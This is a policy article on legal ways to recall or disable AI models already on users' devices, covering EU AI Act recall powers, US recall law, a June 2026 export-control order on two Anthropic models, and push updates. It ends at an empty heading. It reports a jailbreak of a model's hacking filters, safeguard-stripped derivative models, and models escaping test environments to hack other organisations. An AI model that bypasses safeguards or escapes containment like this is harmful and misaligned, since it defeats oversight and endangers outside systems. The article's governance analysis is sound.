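# Legal mechanisms for withdrawing copies of a distributed AI program from users' devices

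## What it means to withdraw a program that people already hold

Withdrawing an AI program, in the broad sense, means stopping new downloads and removing or disabling the copies that people already have on their computers and phones. In EU product-safety law, "withdrawal" means only stopping further supply, and a measure that reaches products already supplied is a "recall". Governments have ordered recalls of cars, medicines and toys for decades. Software is harder to get back, because anyone can duplicate it in minutes and nobody keeps a full list of who has it.

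Some AI products are much harder to withdraw than others. A company can take an afternoon to switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot switch off a model that a stranger has downloaded and runs on a home computer. Much of the relevant law depends on which of these situations a given copy is in.

### What is on the device

An AI model that runs on a laptop has three parts. The largest by far is a file of weights, the numbers produced by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The weights do nothing by themselves, so the second part is an ordinary program that loads them, converts the user's question into numbers, does the arithmetic and turns the result back into words. The third part is the settings, which are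 standing instructions about tone or topics to refuse, and sometimes a filter that screens questions and answers.

Withdrawing a model means removing its weights. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys is in the weights file. If only the surrounding program is deleted, the holder can install another that reads the same weights. Filters provide even less control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially disable safety tools that sit outside it.

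Downloading a model puts a complete copy of the file on the user's disk, and that copy doesn't depend on the original. A developer who deletes the original or takes down the download page stops new downloads from there but doesn't affect the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that no one can roll back all existing copies of published weights. According to the report, removing a model from hosting sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, still creates a significant barrier for casual misusers. Motivated people can get the model from anyone who stored or reposted it, and withdrawn models do reappear.

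Holders often have a legal right to their copies too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares widely used open-source licences, including Apache, MIT and GPL, and describes the right they grant to copy, modify and redistribute as perpetual and irrevocable. A developer who released weights on such terms has no contractual right to demand them back, so the pressure has to come from a public authority or a court.

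### Four kinds of copy

A **hosted model** stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. People who use the ChatGPT website don't have the model's weights on their own machines, so the developer can change or remove the model for everybody at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Users didn't have to install anything and couldn't refuse the change.

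A **connected copy** sits on the user's device but still takes updates or commands from its supplier. Google's Chrome browser provides an everyday example. Since 2024 the desktop version has downloaded Gemini Nano, a small Google model, in the background for jobs such as scam detection, and the files can take up to 4 gigabytes, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Google's *Model management in Chrome* explains that the first time a web page calls on a built-in AI function, the browser estimates the speed of the computer's graphics chip and downloads a suitable version of the model. Later updates and removals are also automatic. In a forum exchange about the feature (Ellis and Steiner, 2025), Google's side answered that users will not know when an update has happened. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for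 no apparent reason* reports Google's statement that Chrome uninstalls the model if a device lacks the resources for it. Many people therefore have model weights they never asked for, on a machine that already contains the software to replace or delete them. Whether a government may order Google to use that software for a withdrawal is mainly a legal question.

A **free-standing copy** runs without any contact with its supplier. For example, a lawyer might download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), such as Google's Gemma 3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, onto an office computer and use it offline on client files that must not reach a cloud company. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) lists confidentiality in law and medicine among the main reasons for running models locally, along with protection against a provider that might raise prices, restrict access or discontinue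 the service. Such users choose a local copy partly because the supplier cannot reach it, and a legal power to reach it would take that protection away.

OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. This figure counts downloads rather than holders, and one automated system may fetch the same file many times. Even so, OpenAI could not have reversed the release as it reversed the GPT-4o update.

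A **derivative** is a model that somebody makes by altering another model's weights. Often the purpose is ordinary, as when a hobbyist compresses a model to fit on a laptop and then posts the smaller file for others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, also lists further training for a new purpose, merging with other models and removing safety mechanisms, and notes that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Thousands of text models now in circulation are derivatives trained specifically to disable safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download ready-made.

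Derivatives also make it hard to say what an order covers. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large model, R1, together with smaller "distillations" of it, which it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models further on R1's output. The distillations' weights are altered copies of Meta's and Alibaba's, but their abilities owe a good deal to R1. People who hold these models would have to guess whether an order to delete R1 "and everything derived from it" applies to them.

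A copy can also move from one category to another. While a Chrome user's laptop is offline, no update can reach the model on it. A free-standing copy becomes the basis for a derivative as soon as its holder starts training it.

### Where a legal order can take hold

A government or claimant that wants copies removed from users' devices can target the developer, an intermediary, the device itself or the person who holds the copy.

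The developer is usually the easiest party to find and has assets to lose. An order to the developer may be enough to withdraw a hosted model or a connected copy. But the developer has about as much power over a free-standing copy as a publisher has over a book on someone's shelf.

Intermediaries are the companies between developer and user: app stores, makers of operating systems, model-hosting sites, and cloud companies that rent out computing power. How much a cloud company can do depends on the model's size. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek's full R1 has to run on multiple servers in a data centre, so many of its users will rent machines from a cloud company that can cut them off. Users who run a distilled version on a laptop don't depend on a cloud company.

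An authority can also act on the device directly, by seizing it or by entering it remotely to delete or disable a file. This can work without the developer's help or the holder's consent. But someone first has to find out which machines hold the model, and a model running offline gives few outward signs.

The remaining option is to legally require holders to delete their copies or face a penalty. Such a rule can in principle cover every copy within a country's borders, but in practice it relies on people to comply, and officials can rarely check whether they have.

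The legal instruments differ as well:

- With a **regulator's order**, an agency uses powers that a statute gives it to tell a company what to do, usually on pain of a fine.
- A **civil injunction** is a court's command to a party in a lawsuit to do something or stop doing it, and disobedience is contempt of court.
- A **warrant** permits officials to search, seize or sometimes alter particular property, without commanding the owner to delete anything.
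- A **criminal ban** makes an act such as possession an offence for everyone it covers, and the state enforces it by prosecuting the people it catches.

| | Developer | Intermediary | Device | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Can switch it off for everyone | Cloud company can cut off the servers | Holds no weights | Has nothing to give up |
| Connected copy | Can send an update that disables or deletes it | App store or system maker can sometimes do the same | Open to updates while online | May be able to block updates |
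| Free-standing copy | Can only stop offering new downloads | Can delist it | Officials must find it, then seize or enter it | Must delete it personally |
| Derivative | May not know it exists | Can delist it after recognising it | Officials must also identify the altered file | May not know where it came from |

### The demand for AI recall in 2023

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed involuntary recalls of AI systems at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He said that a system that broke the rules "must be recalled from the market", whether it had libelled a real person or helped terrorists with a biological weapon. The recall would last until the company could show that the system would never repeat the violation. Russell's argument was largely about incentives. He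 said that no government agency could match the money going into AI development, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing human-level AI. But a company that might go out of business over a recall would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding how its systems worked.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said there had to be a mechanism for recalling or modifying a model because at some point one would pass its tests and later turn out to be unsafe. While a company controls its model, Amodei said, it can monitor use, revoke a user's access or change what the model will do. Once the company has released the model in an uncontrolled way, it can no longer do so: "It's entirely out of your hands." Amodei considered the risks of the open models released up to then relatively limited, but was worried about the ones two or three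 years off.

Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, doubted that consumers would act on a recall, because as a state attorney general he had seen many do nothing about one. He wanted enforcement with "teeth". Russell also suggested computers that run only code that they can verify is safe. A simple version of that check would miss an AI model's weights, because they are data that an already approved program reads.

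Two months later O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned the general idea into a toolkit. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, they cited the Senate hearing and sorted the possible responses to a dangerous model into five groups:

1. restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people;
2. limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
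3. restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering the output;
4. restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
5. shutdown, which runs from "full market removal" to cutting the power and destroying the model.

Companies have shut down AI systems before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a science model, after three days.

Few of the measures on the list work on the lawyer's offline copy. The developer has no account to block and no prompts to count, and the lawyer can remove the filter. The developer can ban certain uses but can't enforce the ban. Removing the model from the market stops other people from getting it but leaves the lawyer's copy in place. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework at the outset to models that people reach through an interface the developer or another upstream party controls, and they call the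 same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Their first recommendation, which they label a prerequisite, is that developers keep control over access.

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use the leaked model to break through the safeguards of a second company's hosted model, which starts to give out dangerous biological information. The second company shuts down its own product, because that is the one it can reach, and then obtains a copy of the leaked model to train its defences against. Nobody in the scenario withdraws the leaked model. The paper's main suggestion for weights already in circulation is to enlist cloud companies, which could work out who is running a model on their servers and turn it off. This would not affect copies on home computers.

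Later work has not removed the assumption that developers keep control of a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections as an unsolved problem. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, found that many protocols in an existing safety framework presuppose a developer who can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. If a model proves unacceptably dangerous after its weights are public, they write, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem, because the release "cannot be reversed". Much of their practical advice therefore concerns the period before release. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, for example, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations.

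## Recall powers of safety and AI regulators

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has allowed the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to recall it. The Commission has not yet used this power, which resembles the recall that Stuart Russell proposed to the US Senate in 2023. The United States has no recall statute for AI, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export-control law to get two models switched off worldwide within hours.

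### Recalling an AI system in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a working application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies build systems on top of it.

Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Because disabling a system counts as recall, a provider can recall software without having it returned.

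Under Article 20, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, must act without waiting for an order. A provider with reason to think that its system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

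Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority evaluates any AI system that it suspects of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the authority tells the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within the normal three-month period, the measure counts as justified across the EU.

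### Recalling a general-purpose model

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence. Article 91 lets the office demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of scientific experts raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary.

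Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, current to 27 July 2026, shows no change by the Omnibus. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Article 93 sets no such condition for recall, although recall is the harsher measure, so a provider would probably argue that it needs at least as much evidence.

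Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a provider that refuses a recall request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't let the Commission itself delete the model. The AI Office may negotiate with the provider before a recall is requested. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by making promises about their conduct. A recall would therefore probably come only after talks had failed, unless the danger was urgent.

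No recall request has become public so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than 30 providers (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). When journalists asked the Commission on 11 September about OpenAI agents that had got into outside systems, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

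In October the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

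### Two gaps in the wording

Article 93 refers to recalling a model, but Article 3 defines recall only for systems. According to the Act's preamble, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, so the Act leaves the recall of a model undefined. The Commission would presumably borrow the definition for systems, since EU courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. The gap hardly matters for a hosted model, because the company would switch it off under any reading. It matters more for a weights file on someone else's disk. The holder can't usefully "return" the file, since sending it back leaves a copy behind, and the developer can't disable it.

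When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can avoid the problem by acting against the system. Article 75 gives it the powers of a national authority in such cases. Christoph, writing before the Omnibus was final, described a plan to make those powers exclusive to the office. The office could use this route against OpenAI's ChatGPT app. But many people run open-weight models in another developer's program, so the developer of the weights is not the provider of the system.

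The other gap comes from the word "deployers". A lawyer who runs Qwen 3 on client files is a deployer, but using the same copy to plan a holiday is personal use and falls outside the term. Read literally, the definition of recall covers copies that people hold for work but not copies they hold only for private purposes.

The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which Article 74 of the AI Act applies to AI systems, may partly close this gap. It defines recall by reference to the "end user", a term that includes consumers, and it allows an authority to require a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable. A national authority could therefore argue that it may order a recall from private users too. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because Article 74 again refers only to systems.

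Even if the argument succeeded, private users would have no duty to delete anything. Once the postponed rules apply, however, professional users ("deployers") will have to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. An Article 79 order can also go to any "operator", which includes deployers, providers and distributors. An authority could therefore try to order a law firm to stop using a system, but it has no such power over a hobbyist.

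### What an open-weight developer could be required to do

A model's release date affects how soon its developer has to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027. DeepSeek has this extra time for R1, which it released in January 2025, but OpenAI doesn't have it for gpt-oss-120b, which it published on 5 August 2025. Publishing a model under an open-source licence removes some paperwork if the model is without systemic risk, but it doesn't exempt the developer from Article 93. The Act does exempt most open-source *systems*, as distinct from models, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under its transparency rules.

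If the Commission decided that gpt-oss-120b was too dangerous to remain in use, it could ask OpenAI to take down the official files, stop offering the model in the EU and ask hosting sites to remove reposted copies. It could also ask for a public warning, direct notice to businesses that OpenAI knows are using the model, and perhaps a safer replacement. These measures would help, and they might well satisfy a definition of recall that covers any measure *aiming* to disable a product.

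OpenAI could not delete the copies already on people's laptops. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to make only "appropriate" requests, and a fine for failing to delete those copies would be hard to defend. A request would not cancel the holders' open-source licence, and it would not bind them directly because Article 93 is addressed to providers.

Derivatives would be harder still to recall. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hobbyist who compresses gpt-oss-120b uses far less, so the Commission would have no new provider to address for the compressed version.

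Google can remove the Gemini Nano copies inside Chrome, so the Commission could plausibly ask it to disable them. The request might not cover people who use Chrome only at home, if they don't count as "deployers".

### Recall law in the United States

American recall laws are much older than the AI Act, and each covers a type of product.

| | Vehicles | Medical devices | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
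| Regulator | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Who declares the defect? | Usually the manufacturer; the regulator can after an investigation | Usually the manufacturer; the regulator can if serious harm or death is reasonably likely | Usually the company, in talks with the regulator; the regulator can after a formal hearing |
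| Who must act? | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, importer or distributor | Manufacturer, distributor or retailer |
| Must private owners comply? | No | No | No |
| Is a stand-alone AI program covered? | No | Yes, if its intended use is medical | Doubtful |

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days, notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. Owners can ignore the notice and keep driving, but Congress has barred dealers from selling new cars with unrepaired recall defects and larger rental companies from renting out cars with such defects. The regulator treats the software in a car as part of the vehicle, so it can require a carmaker to fix a faulty driver-assistance program, but it has no power over a chatbot on a laptop.

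Medical-device law comes closest to covering AI programs, because it depends on what a product is for. A program that its maker sells for finding tumours on scans can be a medical device even without any hardware. A general model such as Gemma 3 doesn't become one when someone asks it about a rash, because its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. It can then order a recall after giving the company a chance for a hearing. Under the statute, however, the recall order may not include recall from individuals, who are only to receive a warning. A mandatory recall would therefore not cover a copy of a dangerous diagnostic program on a patient's home computer.

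The law on consumer products covers "articles" for use in homes, schools and recreation, and doesn't mention software. It deals with physical injury and illness, so the regulator could act against a toy whose built-in AI told children to do something dangerous, but would have a much weaker case against a downloadable program that helped someone write malware. Once a recall is in place, it is illegal to sell the product, even second-hand, but legal to keep it at home.

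None of these laws gave the US government an obvious way to recall a general-purpose model that it considered a cybersecurity threat. In June 2026, the government turned to export controls.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

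The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

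In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States.

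The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that certain exports now need a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

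Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

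By its terms, the letter did not restrict American users' access. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow bypass should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Although the company described this as a recall, the letter legally imposed a licence requirement.

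The order was open to challenge in court. Foreign users of a hosted model send questions and receive answers, but they don't receive the model. Mayer Brown points out that companies had relied on the department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 for the view that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The military-intelligence regulation is also limited to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the general legal framework plausible, and thought the case for control was clearest for the weights themselves.

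Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask, among other things, whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to throw out the order.

Meanwhile Anthropic negotiated with the government and trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June a second letter allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. A third, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic also promised the government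 expanded early access to future models, prompt notice of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. The government had got a product changed quickly, as it might through a recall, but without having to prove a defect under any published standard.

### Why the order could not have switched off downloaded weights

Anthropic could comply within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models. Suppose instead that it had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, and a programmer in Toronto had downloaded them the next day. Even if US export law applies to published weights, the letter of 12 June would have come too late. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, but the programmer's copy would already have been in Canada, and the letter contained no instruction to delete it.

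The new classifier that ended the dispute would also have failed as a remedy here, because it runs separately from the model and someone using the weights at home could leave it out. The order might also have made a correction harder, because sending the programmer a safer version of the weights would have been another export requiring a licence.

A connected copy would fall in between. A ban on transfers would stop new downloads, but an installed model would keep running unless the government also got the supplier to disable it with an update. Forrest (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the episode at the time, warned in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that action after release would not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

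Downloadable models may already have had the ability that worried the government. The House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 family. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone with enough computing power could have done the same work with a model the order didn't cover during the 18 days when the general public couldn't use Fable 5.

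## Removing or disabling software through a compulsory update

Suppliers change the software on people's devices by sending push updates over the internet, often without the user having to act. Regulators have relied on such updates to correct cars and phones that people already owned. A government that wanted to remove an AI model from people's laptops could try to make the supplier send a similar update, but it would reach only the copies that were still connected.

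### How a push update works

An update normally goes through four steps:

1. The supplier prepares a package. It may contain a new version of the program, or only an instruction to delete or disable part of the old one.
2. The supplier signs the package. A program computes a short fingerprint of the contents and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a digital signature.
3. The device downloads the package and checks the signature with a matching public key, which the supplier put there in advance. If anyone has changed the contents since the signing, or signed with a different key, the device rejects the package.
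4. An update program on the device replaces the old files or carries out the deletion. It often reports the result, so the supplier can count how many devices have changed.

The signature on an update prevents criminals from sending users updates of their own. It also prevents governments from doing so, so a state that wants to send an update needs the cooperation of whoever holds the signing key. With that cooperation, an update can remove a whole program, as one did with Kaspersky's antivirus on American customers' computers in 2024.

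Each step can fail. A supplier that has lost its private key can't sign an update the device will accept. Until Google offered to keep the keys for them, Android developers who lost theirs had to publish a new app and ask users to switch. A device won't download the package if it is offline, or if its owner has turned updates off or blocked the supplier's server. Someone who has altered the software may have removed the update program or replaced the public key, in which case the device no longer installs the original supplier's updates.

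AI models are also harder to remove by update because the valuable part, the weights, is a single file. Google could have Chrome delete Gemini Nano from the browser's folder, but this would not remove a copy of the weights that the user had saved elsewhere. Anyone who hears about an order in time can put the model beyond the reach of updates by copying the file.

### How many devices an update reaches

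Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found it unusually easy to replace faulty software in 2025 because it owns its cars and had no private owners to notify. A software release that August had led some taxis to stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided to file a recall only on 2 December, after all the updates had been installed.

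The US regulator NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. On 12 December 2023, after a series of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars that belonged to other people. The filing was formally Tesla's own, although Fortune (2024) says the agency demanded it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars, or about 90%, as remedied in the first quarterly count, for early 2024. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars (98.8%) had been remedied. Progress had almost stopped by then, with 1,858 cars remedied in the last three months and 23,728 still remaining.

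Most Tesla owners had little reason to resist, since they kept their cars and Autopilot. Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 better shows what happens when an update disables the product. The phone's battery could catch fire, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) covered about 1.9 million phones. Owners could get a refund or a replacement. By December 2016, according to Samsung, they had returned more than 93% of the phones. The company then announced an update to stop the rest from charging or working as mobile devices.

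Samsung needed the phone companies to deliver the update, and Verizon, the largest in the US, at first refused, citing the "added risk" to people who had no other phone (Fortune, 2016). It later agreed to send the update, but not until 5 January 2017, so that customers could still reach family and emergency services over the holidays (Verizon, 2016).

Thousands of Verizon customers still somehow avoided the update and kept using their Galaxy Note 7s, as Pressman reported in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won’t Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2017). Verizon responded by connecting their outgoing calls only to customer service or the emergency number, and warned that it might bill them for the full price of the phone, which they had already been refunded. In *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, Kaye (2017) put the response rate at 97% on 24 January and credited an agreement that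 Samsung and the carriers had carried out. If that rate applied to all 1.9 million phones, about 57,000 were still missing. The whole rise from 93% can't be attributed to the update, because Samsung was also offering refunds and a $100 incentive.

Verizon could restrict the last phones because a phone is of limited use without a network, but a language model running on a laptop doesn't need a network connection.

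Germany went further and put pressure on the owners. Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The federal motor vehicle authority, the KBA, forced the company to recall about 2.4 million cars in Germany and update their software, according to *Vier Jahre Abgasskandal* (2019), a review by the German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv. Owners had to take their cars to a workshop. Progress was slow at first. A parliamentary question published by the Deutscher Bundestag cited press reports from about October 2016 that 240,000 cars, a tenth of the total, had been updated. Work on the 1.2-litre engines had begun only that August, instead of in the spring. By 2018 Volkswagen reported that it had updated more than nine in ten cars.

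Owners who still refused could lose the right to drive the car. In August 2018 the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia held that the update was mandatory and that local authorities could take unmodified cars off the road. Autovista24's *German court rules that diesel software updates are mandatory* (2018) reports that one authority had already done so and had threatened another driver with a fine. This pressure depends on registration. German officials can look up who owns a car and whether a workshop has updated it, but no register lists who has a copy of Qwen 3.

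### Whether the update solves the problem

A high installation rate shows that the new software is on the devices, but not that it works. In April 2024, four months after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's fix worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) reports that the original investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla's update was meant to reduce this misuse with larger warnings, stricter attention checks and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

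The agency's letter to Tesla the following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine of them, the car hit something in its path. When the agency's engineers covered the driver-monitoring camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. One part of the fix, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible". The letter gives no crash rate for comparison, so 20 crashes among two million cars don't show whether driving became safer, but the camera test and the optional setting are good reasons to doubt the remedy.

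Waymo installed its fix on every affected vehicle, but that didn't satisfy the regulator either. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the recorded school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Other remote fixes have satisfied the regulator. In June 2026 it closed an investigation into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas after a software recall (Quartz, 2026).

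When no repair is ready, a supplier can switch off the function that causes the danger. Waymo did this after a taxi drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the company changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads at risk of flooding. In November, after its taxis had entered closed motorway lanes, Waymo stopped them from using motorways while it worked on a remedy. That recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). An AI supplier could likewise disable a model's ability to run code and leave the rest working, though the restriction would last only until the user moved the weights to another program.

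On 12 September 2023 France's radio-frequency agency, ANFR, ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 because the phone exceeded the limit on the radio energy a user's hand or leg may absorb (it measured 5.74 watts per kilogram, and the limit is 4). ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023) also required Apple to correct phones already in use, or else recall them. Apple had 15 days to propose a fix, which ANFR expected to be a remote software update. France tested the fix before accepting it.

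The updated phone measured 3.94, and ANFR lifted the sales ban in mainland France the day after the software became available to everyone, without waiting for owners to install it (*IPhone 12 marketing can resume in mainland France*). The ban continued in overseas departments such as Martinique, where the change didn't yet work, until ANFR's *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France* confirmed that a later update covered them. Apple's correction in effect depended on where the phone was. A supplier could use the same technique to disable an AI model only in the country that ordered the withdrawal, though a traveller might then get the model back by crossing a border.

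German owners could be less sure of what they were installing. An appeal ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2022) held that registration offices did not have to check whether the update the KBA required was technically suitable. A year later a lower court found that some Golf models still had unlawful emissions devices after the update, and told the KBA to act. Owners who refused the update had therefore risked losing the use of their cars, even though, in this court's view, the update didn't make the cars lawful.

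A regulator may prefer deleting a language model to removing its ability to help with hacking, simply because deletion is easier to check. Proving that a model has lost that ability is much harder than measuring a phone's emissions, which a laboratory can do in an afternoon.

### Estimating how many copies remain

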